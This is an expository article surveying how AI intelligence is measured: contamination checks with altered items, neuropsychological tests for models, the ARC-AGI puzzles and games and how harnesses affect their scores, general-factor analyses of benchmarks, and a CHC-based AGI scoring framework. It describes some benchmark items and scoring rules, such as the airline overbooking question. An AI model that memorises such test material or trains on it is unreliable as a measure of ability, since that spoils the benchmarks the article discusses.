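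| Model | Neighbouring letters (%) | Every second letter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

People in an earlier study averaged 51.5% on the harder kind of problem, and only GLM-5.3 scored lower. GPT-5.4's result shows that the 2023 failures weren't a permanent limit of language models. The other models still did surprisingly badly on some problems. When they had to find and replace a wrong letter in a sequence of every second letter, Kimi K3 scored 48%, GLM-5.3 scored 7% and Qwen3.8-27B scored 3%.

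Long and colleagues took their puzzles from a benchmark published in 2025, so the newer models may have trained on similar puzzles. They used only one shuffled order, and repeating the experiment with several other orders would be an easy check.

### How changed items detect contamination

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the items, and gets each of the others right with probability q. Its expected score on the published test is:

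original score = m + (1 − m)q

Researchers then write new items that are equally hard. The model has memorised none of these, so its expected score is just q. Rearranging gives:

m = (original score − new score) / (1 − new score)

If the model scores 90% on the original items and 60% on the new ones, m is 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%. This is much larger than the 30-point drop because the model could have solved many of the memorised items anyway.

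The calculation works only if the new items are as hard as the originals, so these experiments need human participants. Hodel and West used people's scores to confirm that their altered puzzles were reasonable, not as a standard for GPT-3 to beat. The same check on Maxim Lott's offline questions would help to show whether memorisation caused the 20-point gap in o3's IQ scores.

A lower score on altered items can have causes other than memorised answers. People recite the alphabet more easily forwards than backwards, for example, without having memorised the answers to a test. Changing the alphabet detects any reliance on familiar material, of which memorised answers are the extreme case. A steady score doesn't rule out practice either, because a model may have trained on thousands of similar puzzles without seeing these particular ones. Altered items also lose their value once they are published,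 so researchers have to keep writing new ones, as de Haan and colleagues did for the false-belief stories.

### Three psychological tests in words and pictures

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, adapted three well-known psychological tests and made text and picture versions of each. They gave the resulting set, NeuroCognition, to ten models from 2025.

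One of the three was Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of puzzles on a three-by-three grid. The picture version had 140 puzzles with eight possible answers each, so guessing would score 12.5%. In the 200 text puzzles, each cell held a string of characters, and the rules involved features such as the number of vowels.

People averaged 81% on the picture puzzles in earlier research, and nine people averaged 43% on the multiple-choice text puzzles. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern, scoring about 28% on pictures and 54% on text. The best model on pictures, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored about 49%. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that the difficulty with pictures comes from the models, not the task. However, counting vowels is a different puzzle from comparing shapes, so the two tests differ in more than their medium. The other two tests are better experiments because their rules stay the same.

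In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker matches a card to one of four others by colour, shape or number. Nobody tells them which feature counts, only whether each match was right. After five correct matches in a row the rule changes without notice, and they have to give up the old one. Psychologists use the test to measure cognitive flexibility. The score for each rule is:

5 / (guesses needed to get five in a row)

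Someone who needs eight guesses scores 0.625. A harder version adds the card's background colour as a fourth possible rule. On that version, GPT-5 scored 0.815 in text and 0.794 in pictures. Eleven people scored 0.792 in text and 0.737 in pictures, or 0.825 and 0.813 when they could see their earlier moves. Several other models were also close to the human scores, but Grok 4.1 Fast dropped from 0.825 in text to 0.077 in pictures. The weaker models often found the right rule and then stopped following it, or returned to one they had already eliminated.

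The third test measures spatial working memory. Tokens are hidden in boxes, and the test-taker opens one box at a time. Each time they find a token, another appears in a box that hasn't yet held one of that kind. The hard version has 12 boxes and two kinds of token, which makes 24 tokens to find in at most 144 guesses. The score is:

(tokens found / tokens required) × (1 − errors / valid guesses)

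An error is reopening a box known to be empty, opening one that can't hold any more tokens, or choosing a box that doesn't exist. In the original test, people have to remember what they have opened. Language models have no memory between turns unless someone supplies it, so Haznitrama and colleagues gave them the full history of moves. They tested people both with and without that history. These are the scores on the hard version:

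| Test-taker | Text only | Pictures only | Pictures and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.631 | 0.989 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.000 | 0.793 | 0.963 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.980 | 0.622 | 0.480 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.866 | 0.005 | 0.265 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.983 | 0.005 | 0.017 |
| People, from memory | 0.838 | 0.891 | 0.845 |
| People, with the history | 0.970 | 0.957 | 0.976 |

GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added text to the pictures, although the text contained no new information about the boxes. People improved when they could see the history, and in a questionnaire they all blamed their mistakes on forgetting. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember the state of the game, while models struggle to use information they have already been given.

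The conclusion fits the human results well, but it needs a qualification for GPT-5. With text alone, GPT-5 made no errors on the hard version, so it could use the information when it was given in words. With pictures alone, it still found every token but made about 38 errors in 99 guesses, and 13 of those errors were attempts to open boxes that didn't exist, so at least part of its trouble was in reading the grid. The problem is even clearer with Grok 4.1 Fast, which named nonexistent boxes in about 121 of its 144 guesses in the combined version. The picture versions also required grid coordinates instead of the box numbers used in the text version, so the format of both the question and the answer changed.

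Other models do support the conclusion. With text alone, Qwen3-VL-235B had no picture to misread, yet it scored 0.760, and about 19 of its 80 guesses were boxes that its own history ruled out.

Haznitrama and colleagues tried several kinds of help. Hints about what patterns to look for did not reliably change scores on the matrix puzzles. Notes that restated the position at every turn didn't reliably help with the box task, and their benefit on the hardest version of the card-sorting task fell just short of statistical significance. Oddly, switching off step-by-step reasoning raised four models' scores on the multiple-choice text matrices. Longer reasoning seems to have given the models more chances to mistake a wrong option for the right one.

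They also compared which versions of the box and card tests were hardest for each test-taker. The order of difficulty was roughly the same for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro as for people. For the other eight models, the order was unrelated to the human one or the reverse of it.

The human scores on the box and card tests are too rough to serve as norms, because they come from 11 people aged 18 to 29, most of whom had some experience of cognitive tasks. The fair comparison for models is with people who could see the history, but a memory test requires much less memory when the history is visible. Haznitrama and colleagues ran each model only three times on these two tests, and some scores varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy picture version of the box test, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

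The models tested are also out of date. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra was solving every Mensa Norway puzzle from the pictures, so the strongest models are probably no longer weak at visual matrices. They may also have improved on the box task, but confirming that would require a new test.

### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet tried to design a test on which practice would help little. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Suppose two systems reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the first is more intelligent if both started with the same knowledge. A high score is therefore weak evidence of intelligence unless we know how much practice went into it.

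Chollet published the paper with a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded to run the tests, describes the format in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

A simple puzzle might show green outlines on a black background. In each "after" grid, the space inside the outlines has turned yellow, except in one outline that has a gap. The rule is to fill only closed shapes, and the test-taker has to draw the result for a new arrangement of outlines. Solving it takes a basic idea of objects and of inside and outside, but no language or specialist knowledge. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising one answer doesn't help with the next.

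Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025, take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. Between two and ten people tried each new puzzle, and the foundation kept only the puzzles that at least two of them solved. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the puzzles is therefore about people collectively, and an average person would score lower.

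ARC-AGI-1 lasted several years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of it with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations, and the best competition score in 2024 was 53.5%. Models that reason step by step then made rapid progress. ARC-AGI-2 fell much faster:

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3 |
| 2025 competition | NVARC, the winning team | 24 |
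| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8 |

The o3 score is from Chollet and colleagues' 2025 paper on ARC-AGI-2, the other 2025 scores are from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), and the last is from ARC Prize's published results table. The competition entries had to run on limited hardware without internet access, so the 24% isn't directly comparable with the commercial scores. Competition entries have improved just as sharply. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% in December 2026 and the best reached 91.25%.

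Some of this progress probably came from practice. Testers at the ARC Prize Foundation found phrases such as "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3. The model had received the ARC grids as numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, so it had almost certainly learned which colour each number stands for from ARC material in its training data. This doesn't prove cheating, because many ARC puzzles are public and anyone may train on them.

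The foundation also describes how a developer could prepare a model without seeing any private puzzles. The developer asks a model to invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then trains it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, most private puzzles would resemble something the model had practised. A search for leaked answers would find nothing, but the score would no longer measure how quickly the model learns.

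Software built around a model raises a similar question. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes Poetiq's system, which has a model write a program for each puzzle, runs the program and fixes its errors. One critic pointed out that a solver built for ARC might be useless for other work. Poetiq replied that the solver was specialised but the larger system behind it was made for general use.

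### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and replaced the static puzzles with small games. The player sees a coloured 64-by-64 grid and can take a few actions, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

Solving a level isn't enough for a good score. If a strong human player needs h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for that level is:

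(h / a)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Taking fewer actions than the person earns a small, capped bonus. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero. Because that person is a better-than-average player, ordinary people don't score 100% either. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

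At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best AI score, 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. Both scores came from a deliberately plain harness (the software that connects a model to a test), because the foundation wanted to exclude harnesses that relied heavily on human knowledge of the games. That choice is supported by results from one hand-built harness, which raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

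OpenAI found a different problem with the plain harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed two settings so that the harness kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

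The 25-point gain closed almost three quarters of the gap between the model and OpenAI's estimate for the average person. So most of the model's apparent inability to learn came from the harness, which had kept it from remembering. OpenAI had an interest in this result, and the public games are easier than the private ones. But both settings were already standard in its products, and neither included advice on how to play.

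ARC Prize now reports scores from two setups. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between turns and summarises long conversations. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness in September 2026, and 99.9% with the adapter. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

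Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that by November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Which model is better at the games therefore depends on the setup. Fable leads by almost nine points on the standard one, but it is slightly behind, at 97.72%, in ARC Prize's results table, which uses Astra's adapted score.

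### What the gap between setups means

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. That was 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort on the standard harness. Most of the difference must come from what the model keeps between moves, because thinking longer before each move can't explain it.

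The adapted score is better evidence of what the system can do. A person playing the games remembers their own theories about how the games work, and nobody would test a person's ability to learn by erasing those theories after every move. The foundation's argument that an AGI shouldn't need special help applies to a harness with strategies for particular games, but hardly to one that preserves the model's own reasoning. The standard score measures only how well different models do under one set of conditions.

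Comparing scores from different setups can mislead. OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%. TNW admits that its own coverage compared this score, which came from a better harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. When both models used the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a huge improvement in a few months, and the better harness can't account for it.

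Neither setup measures everything in Chollet's definition. The score counts a model's actions from its first encounter with a game and excludes all earlier training. Human players also bring a lifetime of experience, but they hadn't practised on thousands of imitation ARC games, whereas a developer could train a model on them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) shows how much deliberate preparation can achieve. Frieder's competition system ran a compressed open model on a single graphics card, tested theories about each game in short bursts of moves, and saved confirmed rules in files. It reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which used a different set of games from the GPT-6 tests. A system designed for ARC and a general-purpose model can thus get similar scores but differ in intelligence as Chollet defines it.

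In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called the system's success impressive and was pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of the games, an approach he had long recommended. But he denied that the result proved AGI, because nobody yet knew how robust the ability was outside the test. He expected the system to be strongest where a computer can check the answer, as it can in a game.

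### How much a low score can prove

In March 2026, people could learn these games without instructions, while the best models scored under 1%. This was reasonable evidence that the models of that month were not yet AGI, even if the harness exaggerated the gap. In July, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol was still behind the average person, even with OpenAI's better settings.

Less than six months after launch, GPT-6 Astra had closed the gap and was playing more efficiently than most people. The scoring formula partly explains why the change looked so sudden. A model that needs ten times as many actions as a strong player scores 1%, one that needs four times as many scores 6%, and one that needs twice as many scores 25%. A steadily improving model can therefore stay near the bottom of the scale for a long time and then cross most of it in one or two releases.

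The foundation also looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, and writes a new version when AI catches up. This selection makes each version start with low AI scores. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo made the same complaint about Detterman's plan to assemble IQ tests that Watson would fail. Still, if the foundation's designers can find simple games that untrained people learn and the best models can't, those models lack something that people have. The low scores are good evidence that this gap exists, but almost no evidence of how large it is.

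*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* concluded from early results on a preview of ARC-AGI-3 that AI systems lacked the capacity for autonomous learning that is central to human intelligence. Language models later mastered the games, so that conclusion now looks wrong, at least for learning on this scale. The test doesn't cover other kinds of learning, such as learning a job over several months, so the high scores don't show whether models can do them.

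A low score is better evidence that a model can't do a task if the score stays low after attempts to rule out other explanations. The foundation used two games to show the effect of hand-built strategies, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on both without a special harness. With the harness, it scored 97.1% on one game, so the right instructions could bring out an ability that the first score didn't show. It still scored 0% on the other game, which is better evidence that the model couldn't do the task, though that result covers only one model and one harness.

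## Correlations across many models and the search for a general factor

Scores on different mental tests correlate across people, and researchers can look for similar correlations among AI systems by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a subtest. They then ask whether a single factor accounts for most of the differences between models.

### From a table of scores to one factor

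Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had scores on all five of these benchmarks:

- MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that includes law and chemistry
- GSM8K, school arithmetic problems written in words
- MATH, problems from mathematics competitions
- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- GPQA Diamond, very hard science questions

The first step is to convert each benchmark's scores to standard deviations from that benchmark's average. Each benchmark then has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 5. The next step is to find the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most from model to model. (The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, or larger weights would always win.) The variance of that sum is the first eigenvalue, and in Krakauer's data it was 4.50:

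4.50 / 5 = 90%

One number for each model therefore captures 90% of the variation in the table of scores. If the five benchmarks were uncorrelated, the figure would be close to 20% in a large sample. It would also be 90% if every pair of benchmarks correlated at 0.875, since (1 + 4 × 0.875) / 5 = 0.90. For human test batteries, the figure is usually 40–60%.

Krakauer calls this number G and scales it so that the weakest of the 19 models gets 0 and the strongest gets 100. Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat, from July 2023, scores 0. GPT-4 scores 58, GPT-4o scores 86, and o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, scores 100.

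### How strong the factor is

Ryan Burnell, Han Hao, Andrew Conway and José Hernández-Orallo published the first study of this kind, *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, in 2023. Conway is one of the psychologists behind process overlap theory, and Hernández-Orallo had argued against giving machines IQ tests. A year later Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. Others have followed:

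| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, Hao, Conway and Hernández-Orallo | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor with 66% of the variation |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One factor with 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Five factors, the first with about 62% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers used slightly different methods. But in all five studies, models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others.

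That includes the 2023 study, even though it found three factors. According to Kearns, its tasks had an average correlation of 0.56. Burnell and colleagues named the factors comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. The study had barely more models than tasks, which makes any estimate unreliable, and its statistical model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement over the number of factors partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling a set of tests broad enough to cover human abilities, and AI systems may need a different set.

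Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-copies until 591 were left. They expected to find four of the broad abilities in CHC theory, but a statistical model with those four abilities gave impossible results. One with a general factor and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading fitted much better.

The average correlation between the tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. Part of the difference comes from the length of the tests. Six of the twelve had 300 or more questions, so luck had little effect on their scores, and the average correlation among the six shorter tests was 0.63. The tests were also alike, since nine came from MMLU and none covered spatial ability, memory or speed. But the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales are also alike, and they correlate at only 0.55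 to 0.60 in people.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has found much the same with a wider range of tests. Its *Benchmark correlations* gives a median correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks, based on how they rank the models. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. If the general factor came only from testing the same subject several times, the correlation across categories would be much lower. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one dimension approximates scores on 39 benchmarks well. The joke name for what remains, "Claudiness", suggests that Anthropic's Claude models have their own pattern of strengths.

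### What might produce the correlations

A general ability would explain these results, but so would several other things, the simplest being the passage of time. Older children do better than younger ones on almost every test, so in a sample of 5- to 15-year-olds, vocabulary and arithmetic scores would correlate strongly with each other, and both would correlate with shoe size. Psychologists avoid this by comparing people of the same age. Studies of AI often mix models from different years, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

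Krakauer corrected for release date by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model was above or below the line. The first factor then accounted for 77% of the variation instead of 90%. So release date explains some of the factor's strength, but most of it remains.

Model size is a more serious alternative explanation for the general factor. Ilić and Gignac found that the factor correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, although extra parameters helped less in larger models. Kearns argues that the factor is mostly a proxy for size. This argument challenges the factor's construct validity, because a score meant to measure ability shouldn't instead measure something developers can look up.

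Kearns analysed scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark whose tasks include spotting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each model's score from its size and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from about 62% to 49% of the variation across the 19 tasks. Even with the effect of size removed, the general factor in models is about as strong as the one in people.

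Kearns's main evidence that the factor is an illusion comes from a new statistical model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores. A standard factor analysis gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variation, while the three largest factors in the new model had 41%, 36% and 14%. But besides adding size, the new model also let scores follow an S-shaped curve that flattens out near the level of guessing and near a perfect score. When Kearns used the curve without size, the three factors had 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve split up the dominant factor, and including size made hardly any difference.

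Another of Kearns's results suggests that the correlations reflect more than size. Kearns set aside each of the 19 tasks in turn and predicted how the best models would do on it. For every task, scores on the other tasks gave better predictions than size alone. Size may also be a cause of ability, since a larger model can learn more facts and more complicated patterns. Removing the effect of size therefore probably removes some real ability too.

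Krakauer also suggests that shared training data could produce the correlations, but doesn't test the idea. Language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, but some learn from more of it or learn it better, which could explain why they score higher. If the text mixes law, mathematics and programming, a model that learns more of it will improve at all three, even if knowing law is no help with mathematics. The result would be a general factor without a general ability, much as in Godfrey Thomson's explanation of g. One way to test this would be to train otherwise identical models on different mixtures of text and see whether extra mathematics improves their law scores.

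Developers also know which benchmarks people pay attention to, and a rich developer can prepare its models for all of them. Krakauer mentions this too but doesn't test it. The obvious check is to use tests that developers haven't prepared for. Haznitrama and colleagues came close by making new versions of card-sorting, box-searching and matrix tests. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on 11 standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be as low as 0.5, but even that would be hard to explain if the standard scores reflected only preparation for those benchmarks.

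### Intelligence or achievement

Ilić and Gignac chose the name "artificial general ability" because they weren't sure that the factor was a form of intelligence. Gignac defines intelligence in terms of solving novel problems, but a language model's training text may contain many problems similar to those in the tests. In that case its scores would measure achievement, as school exam scores do. Ilić and Gignac add that models often fail to apply what they have learned to new situations, and make mistakes that even less able people avoid. They also had no good test of fluid reasoning, such as matrix puzzles. They write that whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement "remains to be determined," although Krakauer says they decided it was achievement.

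To tell whether a general factor across AI models reflects ability or learned material, researchers would need to include problems unlike anything in the training data and see whether the models that do best on existing benchmarks also do best on these. More factor analysis of the same benchmarks wouldn't settle the question, because achievements produce positive correlations as readily as abilities do. Spearman noticed such correlations between children's marks in different school subjects.

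### Whether reasoning models weakened the factor

Krakauer argues that G rose and then fell. The evidence comes from analysing each period's models separately, on the five benchmarks without GPQA Diamond:

| Period | Models | Variation explained by the first factor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64 |

Reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1 arrived in the last period, and Krakauer suggests that they added a second dimension, which separates models that work through long problems from models that rely on what they learned in training.

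Four models are too few to show this, as Krakauer partly concedes by calling the result descriptive. If four models had unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the first factor would still account for about 60% of the variation on average, because so few points nearly always line up somewhat by chance. A figure of 64% is therefore compatible with a general factor that has disappeared and with one that hasn't changed much.

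A comparison of the first two periods on all five benchmarks is more reliable. With seven models in each period, the first factor's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. Reasoning models can't have caused this fall, because they came out after it. Krakauer attributes it to developers specialising, for example by training some models especially for programming.

Another possibility is that the models had become more alike in overall ability. Height predicts who would win at basketball much less well among professionals than in the general population, because nearly all professionals are tall. When models are close together and near the top of a benchmark, the remaining differences in their scores come mostly from luck or strengths in one subject. Correlations would then fall even if the abilities were related in the same way as before.

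The general factor was still strong after reasoning models arrived. Haznitrama and colleagues used benchmarks from 2025, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Each benchmark's correlation with the factor was between 0.77 and 0.94.

Krakauer also removed the general factor from the scores and examined the remaining correlations. Seven of the ten were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. Krakauer interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs, in which improving one skill weakens another. But the average would be negative even without trade-offs. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the general factor, so once it is removed, each model's five leftover scores must add up to about zero. If the leftover scores vary by similar amounts on each benchmark, their average correlation must be about −0.25.

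After the general factor was accounted for, MATH and GPQA Diamond still had a correlation of 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval had one of 0.53. These pairs may reflect two narrower abilities under the general one, roughly hard reasoning and carefully carrying out routine steps. With only 19 models, this is tentative and worth testing on a larger sample.

### Why a strong factor does not show breadth

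Suppose that the correlations do come from a real general ability. They still wouldn't show that any model has the range of abilities that people have. The scores in this table are invented:

| Test-taker | Law exam (%) | Programming (%) | Reading clock faces (%) | Learning a job over a month (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| Model B | 60 | 50 | 4 | 0 |
| Model C | 70 | 60 | 6 | 0 |
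| Model D | 80 | 70 | 8 | 0 |
| Typical adult | 40 | 10 | 95 | 90 |

Among the four models, scores on the first three tests correlate perfectly. The first eigenvalue is 3 out of a possible 3, so the general factor accounts for 100% of the variation in those scores. Model D's law score predicts its clock score exactly, but that clock score is 8%, compared with 95% for a typical adult.

The general factor doesn't reflect this weakness because a correlation depends only on how far each score is from the average for that test. If every model's clock score were 80 points higher, the factor analysis would give the same result. It measures whether models that score higher on one test also tend to score higher on others, not how the models compare with people.

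All the models score zero on the last test, so there are no differences to correlate, and a researcher has to leave the test out. The general factor still accounts for 100% of the variation in the remaining tests. Factor analysis therefore can't detect an ability that every model lacks, however important it is.

Factor analysis also cannot detect an ability that nobody has tested. In Haznitrama and colleagues' study, models' scores on the picture version of the matrix puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks, most of which use text. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate correlation, but the strong factor among the standard benchmarks did not guarantee that scores on the picture puzzles would correlate with them.

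Adding more benchmarks would help, but no set can be proven complete. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, points out that an ability such as mathematical reasoning can appear in endlessly many situations. Even a very long test may therefore leave out something important.

The same limits apply to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining 41 benchmarks into one number. The index is useful for tracking progress. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of reasoning. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached about 162. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, with no human norm sample, so the score is not an IQ, although it looks like one.

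*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes an attempt to put people on the same scale as AI models. A single scale requires each benchmark to have one level of difficulty, but some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models. The attempt therefore uses four skills instead of one.

Confusing correlation with breadth can also make AI look less general than it is. If every model were excellent at everything, and the small differences between them were unrelated, there would be no general factor. Krakauer concludes from the first factor's fall from 92% to 77% between two periods that AI is not moving towards AGI. But the models' average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the same periods.

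## Measuring the whole range of human abilities

To find out how broad a model's abilities are, researchers have to test each ability and compare the results with what people can do, because correlations between benchmarks can't show this. Two teams have published plans for doing so across all of human cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues released theirs in October 2025 and used it to score GPT-4 and GPT-5. Burnell and colleagues published a stricter method in March 2026, but their paper doesn't apply it to any real system.

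### Ten domains worth 10% each

Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten domains from CHC theory and make each worth 10% of an "AGI score". A system that reaches 100% counts as an AGI. They divide each domain's 10% among narrower abilities, such as 2% for deduction and 1% for planning.

In people, a test of fluid reasoning predicts performance on many other mental tasks, which would be a reason to give it extra weight. Hendrycks and colleagues write that this correlation "does not necessarily hold for AI systems", so they weight all domains equally rather than assume that any domain matters more than another.

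The framework is a set of task specifications, not a dataset. For each ability it describes a task, gives examples and often names a benchmark with a pass mark. A person tries the tasks on a system and decides which ones it can do. These are the results:

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4, 2023 (%) | GPT-5, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
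| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, theory of mind, planning, adapting to new rules | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
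| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly and recalling facts without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and creating images and videos | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

(The paper's summary gives GPT-5 58%, because it counts 5% for working memory. The itemised working memory scores add up to 4%, and the project's website uses 57%.)

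GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 12 of those points came from seeing and hearing, which the 2023 version of GPT-4 couldn't do at all. At least 30 of the 100 points require images or sound, so a system that takes only text can't score above 70%.

### Full marks in mathematics

The mathematics domain has five areas worth 2% each: arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. A system earns 1% for basic competence in an area and the other 1% for proficiency. It can show proficiency in arithmetic, for example, by scoring above 95% on the school problems in GSM8K.

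One of the harder probability questions concerns an airline that has accepted 12 reservations for a plane with 10 seats. Seven of the passengers will certainly turn up, and each of the other five has a 50% chance of doing so. How likely is it that there will be too few seats? That happens if at least four of the five come. There are 2⁵, or 32, equally likely combinations of people turning up or not, and in six of them at least four come:

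(5 + 1) / 32 ≈ 0.19

GPT-4 earned full marks in arithmetic, half marks in algebra and probability, and nothing in geometry or calculus. GPT-5 earned all ten points.

The hardest questions are at the level of an undergraduate course. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) points out that the best language models were reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by October 2025, but this adds nothing to a model's AGI score. (Adam Khoja also helped write the framework.) Capping the difficulty avoids one problem with averaging IQ scores, because superhuman mathematics can't make up for a missing ability elsewhere.

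The mathematics benchmarks are public, so the answers may have been in a model's training data. Hendrycks and colleagues tell graders to check for this by rewording questions or using similar new ones. Their paper reports GPT-5's final scores but not the results of any such checks.

### A zero for long-term memory

To test long-term memory storage, a grader gives the system some new information, then asks about it in a new session after the system has had 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experience. The system can't use external tools such as internet search.

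| Part | Share (%) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Linking unrelated things | 4 | Naming people from their faces or voices, following a user's style preferences, using a cipher learned earlier |
| Remembering meaning | 3 | Explaining the plot of a 3,000-word story or a film, summarising last week's conversations |
| Remembering exact details | 3 | Repeating a phone number or limerick, listing 10 to 20 words, redrawing a circuit diagram |

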